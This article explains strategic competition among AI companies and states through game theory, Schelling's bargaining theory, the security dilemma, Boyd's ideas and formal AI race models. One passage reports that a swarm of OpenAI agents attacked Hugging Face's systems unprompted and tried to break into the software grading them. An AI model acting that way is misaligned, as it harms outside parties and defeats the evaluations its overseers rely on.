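# Strategic competition among AI developers and states: how rivals race and change each other's incentives

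## Who competes over AI, for what, and the basic games

Strategic competition over artificial intelligence is the rivalry among the companies that build the most capable AI models, and among the governments that want those models for economic, military and political ends. It is strategic in the game-theory sense that what one side gains from speed or caution depends on what its rivals choose. Commentators usually call it a race, meaning a competition in which arriving before rivals is worth more, so each side has a reason to speed up. Speeding up can reduce safety effort, which is the time, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to making a model less likely to cause harm.

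Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Kumari reported in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) that President Trump opposed any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Both positions depend on a guess about what rivals would do next.

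### Developers, states and AI systems

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China, so a Chinese company has many rivals at home. Developers compete for users, revenue, and the high valuations that matter to companies heading for a stock-market listing. They also compete for computing power and staff. Money buys chips, which help a company attract the people who build its next product. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Chinese companies pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American frontier companies pay, and that a shortage of chips leaves those researchers less free to try new ideas.

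States want AI for national power. The US and China would both presumably value systems that find software vulnerabilities or strengthen cyber operations, as Bharath Reddy observed in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. They also compete for influence over standards, since the countries that control the leading models and chips are likely to write the rules for everyone else. Countries can also gain influence when their models are popular abroad. According to a figure Kumari cites, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of open-source model downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

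The remaining competitors are AI systems that act for a company or a government. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to company figures quoted in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). An agent's aims come from its training and instructions, and they can differ from what its owner wants. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage. Part of the difficulty for a rival is telling whether an attack by agents was their owner's decision.

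The Indian Express piece describes the result as a collective action problem at two levels, in which companies cannot slow down because of rival companies and countries cannot because of rival countries. The two levels also affect each other. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model topped a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours of its release. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded by arguing that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

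States also put pressure on companies. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how Asian data centers rent computing power to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Amodei wants a larger American lead because, he argues, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also runs a company that gains from weaker Chinese rivals. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. This is a gap in the argument, because a bigger lead creates no room for caution if no lead ever counts as enough.

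### The standing in December 2026

American companies lead. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many tests into one Intelligence Index, placed Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five positions, with Google next. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, Tom's Hardware reported. Google was first and the best Chinese model 22nd in the Arena site's overall ranking, which is based on users' votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization, found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months in data from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber skills, and only for the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), which is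 Chinese. Tom's Hardware says the overall gap could be up to nine months, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. All of these figures cover released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models that are reportedly far more capable (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*), and some of their staff think these are too unsafe to release, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). The true gap between competitors is therefore uncertain, and the competitors may not know it either.

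### Race or restrain: one table, three games

Game theory reduces a rivalry to its players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values each outcome. Here the two players, A and B, could be companies or states. Each chooses to race or to restrain itself without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The first in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

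| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it does better whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the choice usually called defecting.

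Reassurance doesn't help in this game, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, to get 4 instead of 3. Changing the payoffs can help. With these numbers, any penalty larger than 1 on whoever races makes restraint the dominant strategy. A penalty of 2, for example, cuts the payoff from racing to 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while restraint still yields 3 and 0. Governments can impose such a penalty, but others can change the payoffs too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is his own company's account of its influence, though the mechanism is plausible enough.

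The payoff for racing alone might be lower than the 4 in the original table, for instance because the winner of a hasty race has to live with whatever it built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of control over superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work) as a harm to both the developer and its rival. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, A prefers to restrain if it expects B to restrain (3 against 2) and to race if it expects B to race (1 against 0). B has the same preferences, and game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

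The trust dilemma has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. Assurance can therefore work without punishment, because A only needs to be confident enough that B is holding back. Verification, or checking that a rival is keeping to an agreement, can provide that confidence. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access is meant to do this among companies.

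The last variation restores the 4 and lowers the payoff when both race from 1 to −1, which makes a two-sided race the worst result for each. A now does best to race if B restrains and to restrain if B races. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In two of its equilibria, one side races and the other restrains. In a third, each side chooses at random, racing with probability one half given these payoffs, so both race a quarter of the time.

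A credible commitment can settle a game of chicken. If B sees that A has made itself unable to stop, B does best to give way, getting 0 instead of −1, while A gets 4. This avoids a collision but rewards whoever commits first, and if both commit at once, they crash. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium in this game, so sustaining it would again require changing the payoffs.

Many other games are possible. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave in such situations, starts from 144 strategically distinct two-player games with two choices each, of which 12 are symmetric like those above. People disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. The answer depends heavily on how bad each country thinks losing control of AI would be.

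### What lies behind the numbers

First-mover advantage is the extra gain from reaching a capability before rivals. In a post that Liberty quoted, an OpenAI manager said that while only the company's staff could use its Astra model, the model raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. In the table, a bigger first-mover advantage raises the payoff for racing alone.

The risk of disaster gives rivals a reason to be cautious, and it can change which game they are playing. A hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 61 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. In a single round, each company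 gets 2 if both choose unsafe and 1 if both choose safe, so there is no dilemma. Theorists call this game Deadlock. Over the whole race, two companies that always play safe can expect 59 each, while two that always play unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster over the race passes about 13 percent, both companies do better if both always play safe, although the unsafe choice still has the higher immediate payoff in every round.

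An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the person making a choice does not count. If a company's agents break into a hospital's computers, the harm to patients is missing from the company's payoffs. So a payoff table can describe the players' incentives perfectly and still leave out most of the harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that companies care about a disaster only because it reduces their own profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted some of society's losses.

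### A finish line or a continuing contest

In some models of AI competition, whoever reaches a finish line first takes the prize and the contest ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies instead earn profits continuously. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company with a continuing business has more to lose from a disaster, and less to gain from a small lead, than one racing for a single prize. Suppose two equal companies race for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, so each can expect 50. Cutting corners would raise one company's chance of winning to 70 percent, at a 10 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 70, or 63, so it cuts corners. Now suppose each company already expects future profits worth 100, and the lead from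 cutting corners would raise them to 110. With the same 10 percent risk, cutting corners is worth 0.9 × 110, or 99, so the company does slightly better by being careful. If the lead raised profits by 12 percent, cutting corners would again be the more profitable choice.

The market for released models looks like a continuing contest, since no developer has reached a milestone that put the others out of business. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 models between them in the six weeks to November 18, 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in one ranking between July and September.

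The case for a finish line rests on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, better AI. If that process lets a small lead compound, the first company to get it fully working might never be caught. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that companies already stand to make far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of what they have now, which also gives them a reason to keep their best models for internal use. Nobody knows whether such a finish line exists, but players act on the payoffs they believe in, so a company or government that expects one has reason to race for it even if there turns out to be none.

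## Theories of how one side changes another's choices

In the simple games of racing and restraint, each side's options and payoffs are fixed. Real rivals put much of their effort into shaping, which means acting to change what the other side finds it best to do. The classic account of how to do this is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling, an economist, treated most conflicts as bargaining, even between enemies, because each side's success depends partly on the other's decisions and both usually want to avoid some outcome, such as all-out war. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), many soldiers believe that one fights an enemy rather than bargaining with it, and they dislike the idea that coercion needs the enemy's cooperation.

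### Gaining by giving up an option

One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows both figures, he has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment, a step that limits one's own later choices in a way that others can see and believe.

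Here the buyer's gain is the seller's loss, but a commitment can also help both sides. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to race or restrain. A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B has those of a trust dilemma, because A values racing alone at 4 and B values it at only 2. (The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
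| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. B knows this, so B races too, and each gets a payoff of 1. But if A first makes itself unable to race, perhaps by leasing its chips to other users for a year, and B sees this, then B can get 3 by holding back or 2 by racing. B therefore holds back, and both get 3. A gains 2 by giving up its option to race.

The move fails if B cannot observe it. B still expects A to race, so B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had with its chips. A can foresee this, so it will keep its chips. Announcing the lease is not enough, because A would want B to believe the announcement even if it were false. B has the same payoffs as in the earlier trust dilemma, so it restrains only if it thinks it more likely than not that A cannot race. To persuade B of this, A needs some form of verification.

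Commitments can fail in other ways. The seller of the house could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. Both sides may also commit at the same time to incompatible positions. Schelling pointed out that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, so they use whatever they have. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their own jobs if they settled for less. Governments negotiate under laws that only an absent legislature can change.

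The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Schelling recalled in a later essay, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he continually saw the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But he conceded in the 1960 book that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an intuitive or accidental one.

### Threats and promises

A threat is a commitment to respond to the other side's misbehavior in a way one would rather not when the time comes. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says instead that he will call the police, Schelling would call this a warning, since the homeowner would want to call them anyway.

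Suppose one player moves first and chooses between two divisions. One gives it 2 and the other player 1, while the other gives it only 1 and the other player more. Without a threat, it takes the 2. The second player can threaten to leave both with nothing if the first takes the 2. If the first player believes this, it is choosing between 0 and 1, so it gives way. Otherwise it takes the 2, and the second player then has no reason to carry out the threat, since that would reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0. The threat's success depends on its credibility, meaning the target's belief that the threatener would carry it out. A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target.

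Very large threats tend to lack credibility, so Schelling suggested dividing them into steps. A donor who threatens to end all aid over one misuse of funds probably won't do it, but the donor can cut aid slightly after each misuse, and the first few cuts make the threat of more believable. The threatener should also leave itself little discretion, because if the limits of the forbidden act are vague, both sides will want to agree afterwards that nobody crossed them. For the same reason, a threat has to be tied to something visible. A government can see a large data center but not an intention to build superintelligence. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

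Every threat also implies a promise not to punish a target that complies, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. A kidnapper may want to free a captive who is willing to promise not to testify, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. The legal "right" to be sued helps a company borrow money because lenders know they can take it to court if it breaks its promise to repay.

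When no court can enforce an agreement, the parties can again proceed in steps. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns paying $10,000, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than $10,000 at a time. Whoever pays last may still be tempted to cheat, but by then only $10,000 is at stake.

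### Where rivals draw the line

Rivals often have to settle on a limit without being able to negotiate it. Schelling argued that they look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each to expect the other to expect it. He asked an informal sample of people to pick heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to; 36 chose heads and six chose tails. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. He noted that the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station.

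Focal points can also settle disputes. When two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100, knowing they would get nothing if the claims totaled more than $100, 36 of 40 asked for $50. In another game, player A earned $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, with the amounts reversed if both chose tails. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although B's would have earned more if both players had chosen tails. Players paired at random from these groups would match about 58 percent of the time, a modest improvement over the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The samples were small and unscientific, and there was no hostility between the players.

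Focal points tend to be simple. A union can hold out for $2.00 an hour, or for a principle such as profit sharing, more convincingly than for $2.0714. Similarly, AI developers might find it easier to agree to start no new training runs than to slow progress by 30 percent, because 30 percent is an arbitrary figure.

### Deterrence and compellence

War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College transcript, explains that deterrence means using threats to stop a rival from doing something, while compellence means using them to make it do something or give up what it has already started. Threatening a rival so that it doesn't begin a training run is therefore deterrence, but once the run is under way, a threat to make the rival shut it down is compellence.

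Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), introduced the term "compellence" and argued that compelling a rival is usually harder than deterring one. A deterrer can set a limit and wait, and the rival complies by doing nothing and can claim it never meant to act. A compeller has to set a deadline, often has to start inflicting harm, and must convince the rival that the harm will stop if it gives in. The rival then has to back down in public. In an earlier book, Schelling noted that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening eviction. The pressure on the tenants grows over time, and they can end it by leaving.

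The best-known attempt to apply this kind of thinking was Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that began in 1965 and failed to make North Vietnam abandon the war in the South. Schelling became an adviser on the direction of the Vietnam War, and especially on Rolling Thunder, through his work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) presents his work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military force instead of political insight and diplomacy.

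The underlying complaint is about the rational-actor assumption, which holds that a rival has consistent aims and calculates how best to serve them. Schelling acknowledged in 1960 that results based on this assumption might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature, but he defended it as a productive way to build theory. He also warned that a British or French officer could not work out by introspection how terrible a penalty would deter an Algerian or Kenyan insurgent. His defense of the theory is fair, but it is less help to a government, which has to guess what its rival values before making a threat.

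Deterrence is also hard to test against the historical record. If a rival does nothing, the threat may have worked, or the rival may never have planned to act. If a threat fails, defenders of the theory can say that the rival didn't believe it, or cared more about the stakes than anyone realized.

### When protection looks like a threat

States also alarm each other without making threats. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) credits him with a rational foundation for the "spiral model", in which states drive each other into competition even when they all act rationally and want only security.

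The same build-up can therefore deter one rival and provoke another. Suppose an aggressive neighbor would gain 10 from a successful attack, has a 60 percent chance of success, and would lose 4 by attacking whether or not it succeeded. Its expected net gain is 2, so it attacks. If a build-up cuts its chance of success to 30 percent, it expects to lose 1, so it does not attack. Now suppose the neighbor only wants to be safe, and would lose 20 if someone conquered it. The build-up raises its risk of conquest from 10 to 30 percent, so its expected loss rises from 2 to 6. If it can restore the old risk by spending 3 on weapons of its own, it will do so. The state that built up first has then gained little security, and both have paid for weapons. These numbers are invented, but any government that misjudges which kind of neighbor it has will either invite an attack or start an arms race.

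Jervis identified two conditions that decide how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The other is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The two conditions combine to give four possible situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
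|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | The most dangerous case: states arm out of fear and may want to strike first | Build-ups cause alarm, but each state can be fairly safe without endangering others |
| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can signal their aims, though an aggressor still has an opening | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

If the state in the example had built fortifications that were useless for attack, it would have deterred the aggressive neighbor without putting the peaceful one at greater risk. A strong defense also reduces the harm from trusting a rival that turns out to be racing. If better defenses raised the payoff for restraining alone in the trust dilemma from 0 to 0.5, restraint would be a player's better choice when it thought its rival's chance of restraining was above one third, instead of above one half.

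In AI, offensive and defensive preparations often look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a rival that sees only the model's test scores can't tell which use the owner intends. The distinction is unclear even in conventional warfare, because a fortified border can free troops to attack elsewhere.

### Isolating a rival and attracting others

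John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and aircraft designer who died in 1997, thought about conflict in terms of connections. He presented his ideas in briefings he revised for years. Air University Press published the August 1987 version as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). It includes *Patterns of Conflict*, a long survey of military history, and *The Strategic Game of ? and ?*, whose missing words are "interaction" and "isolation". The aim of the game is to reduce an adversary's ability to communicate or interact with its surroundings while maintaining or improving one's own.

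Boyd divided isolation into three kinds. Physical isolation cuts an adversary off from allies, supplies and information. Mental isolation leaves it unable to make sense of events, for instance because its opponent keeps acting before it can respond. Boyd described this as getting inside the adversary's OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Adversaries isolate themselves morally when they visibly benefit at others' expense while breaking rules they claim to uphold. (One slide in the 2018 edition swaps the definitions of physical and mental isolation, as the slides after it make clear.)

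In his slides, Boyd therefore argues that a nation's grand strategy should strengthen its own determination, weaken that of its adversaries, and win support for its cause from neutrals and even adversaries. The Marine Corps Association's *The "Grand Ideal"* quotes a similar passage, in which he says that lasting success needs a unifying vision that can "attract the uncommitted". An uncommitted party is a country, customer, worker or other actor that has not taken a side and whose choice affects the competition. Boyd advised respecting such parties' cultures, showing that one means them no harm, and giving supporters better treatment. He also advised fixing one's own flaws and exposing the gap between what adversaries profess and what they do. An AI company that advertises its caution and then breaks its own safety rules would be open to this kind of attack.

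Boyd's arguments for these conclusions vary in strength. He argued that people and groups who look only inward become confused, drawing on Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the law that disorder grows in a closed system. But Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs and Heisenberg's principle matters for particles, so they are at best analogies for governments. His readings also included a news report about young rats that lost up to 45 percent of their bone strength in orbit, which is evidence about weightlessness more than isolation. He had better evidence for the value of speed, from tests in which the fighter plane that could switch maneuvers faster beat its competitor. But those tests were about dogfights, and a government has far more time than a pilot to recover from confusion.

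Grant Hammond, who edited the 2018 volume, admits that he has seen 19 versions of the briefing and that Boyd may have skipped steps in the logic, but he replies that Boyd meant the briefings as conversations, not doctrine. Hammond also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who classed the OODA loop as a general theory of strategy because of its insight and wide application. Boyd wrote down so little that many readers have had to infer what he meant. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) addresses this problem by publishing his slides with transcripts of his lectures. These replies help readers interpret Boyd, and Gray's praise gives the theory some support, but none of this tests whether states that follow Boyd's advice do better than states that don't.

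### When a threat costs support

A threat of the kind Schelling described works only if the rival receives it, understands it and is able to comply. He noted that people can sometimes defeat a threat by making themselves impossible to reach. Boyd wanted to cut an adversary's communications and distort its picture of events. A government in that condition may not recognize an offer, or may be unable to make its own forces stop. Boyd's approach suits a war that one side intends to win outright, but it looks like a poor way to get a rival to keep an agreement.

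Schelling and Boyd also saw onlookers differently. Schelling saw them mainly as an audience to be convinced of one's firmness, since carrying out one threat makes the next more credible. Boyd saw them as possible supporters, whom the punishment that impresses a rival may drive away. Suppose a concession from a rival is worth 10 to a government, and good relations with each of five neutral countries are worth 3. A threat that wins the concession but alienates four of those countries leaves the government 2 worse off. Some ways of becoming credible alienate onlookers further. In one of Schelling's examples, a man says he will stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Looking that way also makes the neighbors less likely to go into business with him.

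Schelling considered public opinion. He observed that slow pressure lets the threatener blame the victim's stubbornness for the result, and that publicity can prevent a threat that its maker would be ashamed for others to know about. So a government probably loses less support over a threat when onlookers think the demand is fair. A government that threatened to retaliate for cyberattacks on its hospitals would lose little support. If it made the same threat to win a bigger share of the AI market, neutral countries might start to wonder whether they would be threatened next.

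## Models of developers who trade safety for speed

In the discussion so far, each side either races or holds back. A real developer also chooses how much safety effort to make while it races, and its rivals' choices affect how much it can make without falling behind. In several simple formal models of this choice, each developer sets its level of caution once, without seeing what the others choose. One of them then wins, and a disaster either happens or doesn't.

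### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Capability is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
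- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe success. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

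Suppose there are two teams, and both know each other's capabilities. Call the more capable team the leader, the other the laggard, and the difference in capability the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can beat it only with a safety level below s − Δ. The laggard therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
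- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff.

The laggard stays behind when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Less safe equilibria can exist, in which the laggard takes so few precautions that it would regret winning. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also arrive at Δ/e, as the limiting case of a model that includes luck.

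With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The laggard then gets 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) by staying behind and slightly less by overtaking. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take full precautions.

In this model, the leader has no reason to commit to being careful. If enmity were 1 and the leader bound itself to full safety, the laggard would win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall from 70 percent to about 30 percent, but the leader's payoff would fall from 0.3 to 0.

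Lowering enmity is more promising. Developers could do this by pledging in advance to share the winner's profits, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines in an extension of the model. If enmity is again 1 and the winner must give the loser a quarter of its gains, then by the same comparison, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.45. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.34, and the laggard's rises from 0 to about 0.11.

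### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when teams know less and when there are more teams. The table below applies their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. This value of μ means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
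|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on invented units, so only their order is meaningful. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams raises the risk because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. Each team wins half the time when there are two and a fifth of the time when there are five, but skipping a given precaution adds the same amount to its chance of winning in both cases. When every team knows all the capabilities, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two, which leaves the leader less room for caution. In this example, the average lead drops from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

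As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

Knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger for a related reason. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak, so a reckless winner requires every team to be weak. When all capabilities are public, a reckless winner requires only that the top two teams be close. The paper's formulas don't always support its abstract's conclusion that danger grows as teams learn more about each other. With two teams and with μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if everyone knows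 both. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a government could hardly arrange that.

### When the better performer can lose

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring side a chance to win. Two states face the same choice between performance and safety, and state 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a score advantage of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1 and 95 percent of the time if m is 10.

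A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety adds more to the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved this for states that know nothing about capabilities and for states that know only their own. When capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher when decisiveness (m) is extremely large than when it is close to zero.

Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut back on safety if they turn out to be close. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, publicity is safer until the race's decisiveness, m, reaches about 6, where a score advantage of 0.3 wins 86 percent of the time. Secrecy is safer in more decisive races, but its benefit doesn't keep growing. With the same values, the formulas for a race that the best performer always wins give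 a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or secret. The argument for secrecy is therefore weaker than the 2013 results suggest, at least among rivals who can't be sure that a small lead will win.

A losing state might also cause a disaster, for instance while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this possibility leads both states to take fewer precautions, because each state's own efforts do less to protect its prize. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level was already at its maximum.

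The paper illustrates its results with cases such as the space race and the atomic bomb. How decisive the bomb race was had to be inferred from how confident officials and scientists sounded, so that case is a weak test of them. The paper's warning that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous still seems sound, because states that believe a small lead will win have more reason to cut corners.

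### Dividing an industry's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases the share devoted to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

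When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it safely, a disaster is worth −30 to every company, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent whoever builds AGI first. A company's expected value from being first is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. If a rival is first, its expected value is −0.3 × 30, or −9. The company would prefer that nobody build AGI, an outcome worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, the company would rather be first.

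A worse disaster doesn't change this. If the loss is 300 instead of 30, coming first is worth −83 and coming second −90, so coming first is still better by 7. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment, because a loss that falls equally on every company cancels out of the comparison.

The cancellation holds only if the company doesn't affect the overall risk. Suppose that joining the race gives it an even chance of winning but raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 35 percent. If a disaster is worth −30, joining is worth −7.25 and staying out −9, so the company joins. If a disaster is worth −300, joining is worth about −102 and staying out −90, so the company stays out. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to stay out if it thinks that its entry would make everyone else less careful and that a disaster would be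 bad enough.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of companies. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few companies, because they leave more for safety, but they raise it when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That advice has a drawback that the risk of doom does not include. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) repeats a warning that a company with a decisive lead could turn its economic dominance into political control.

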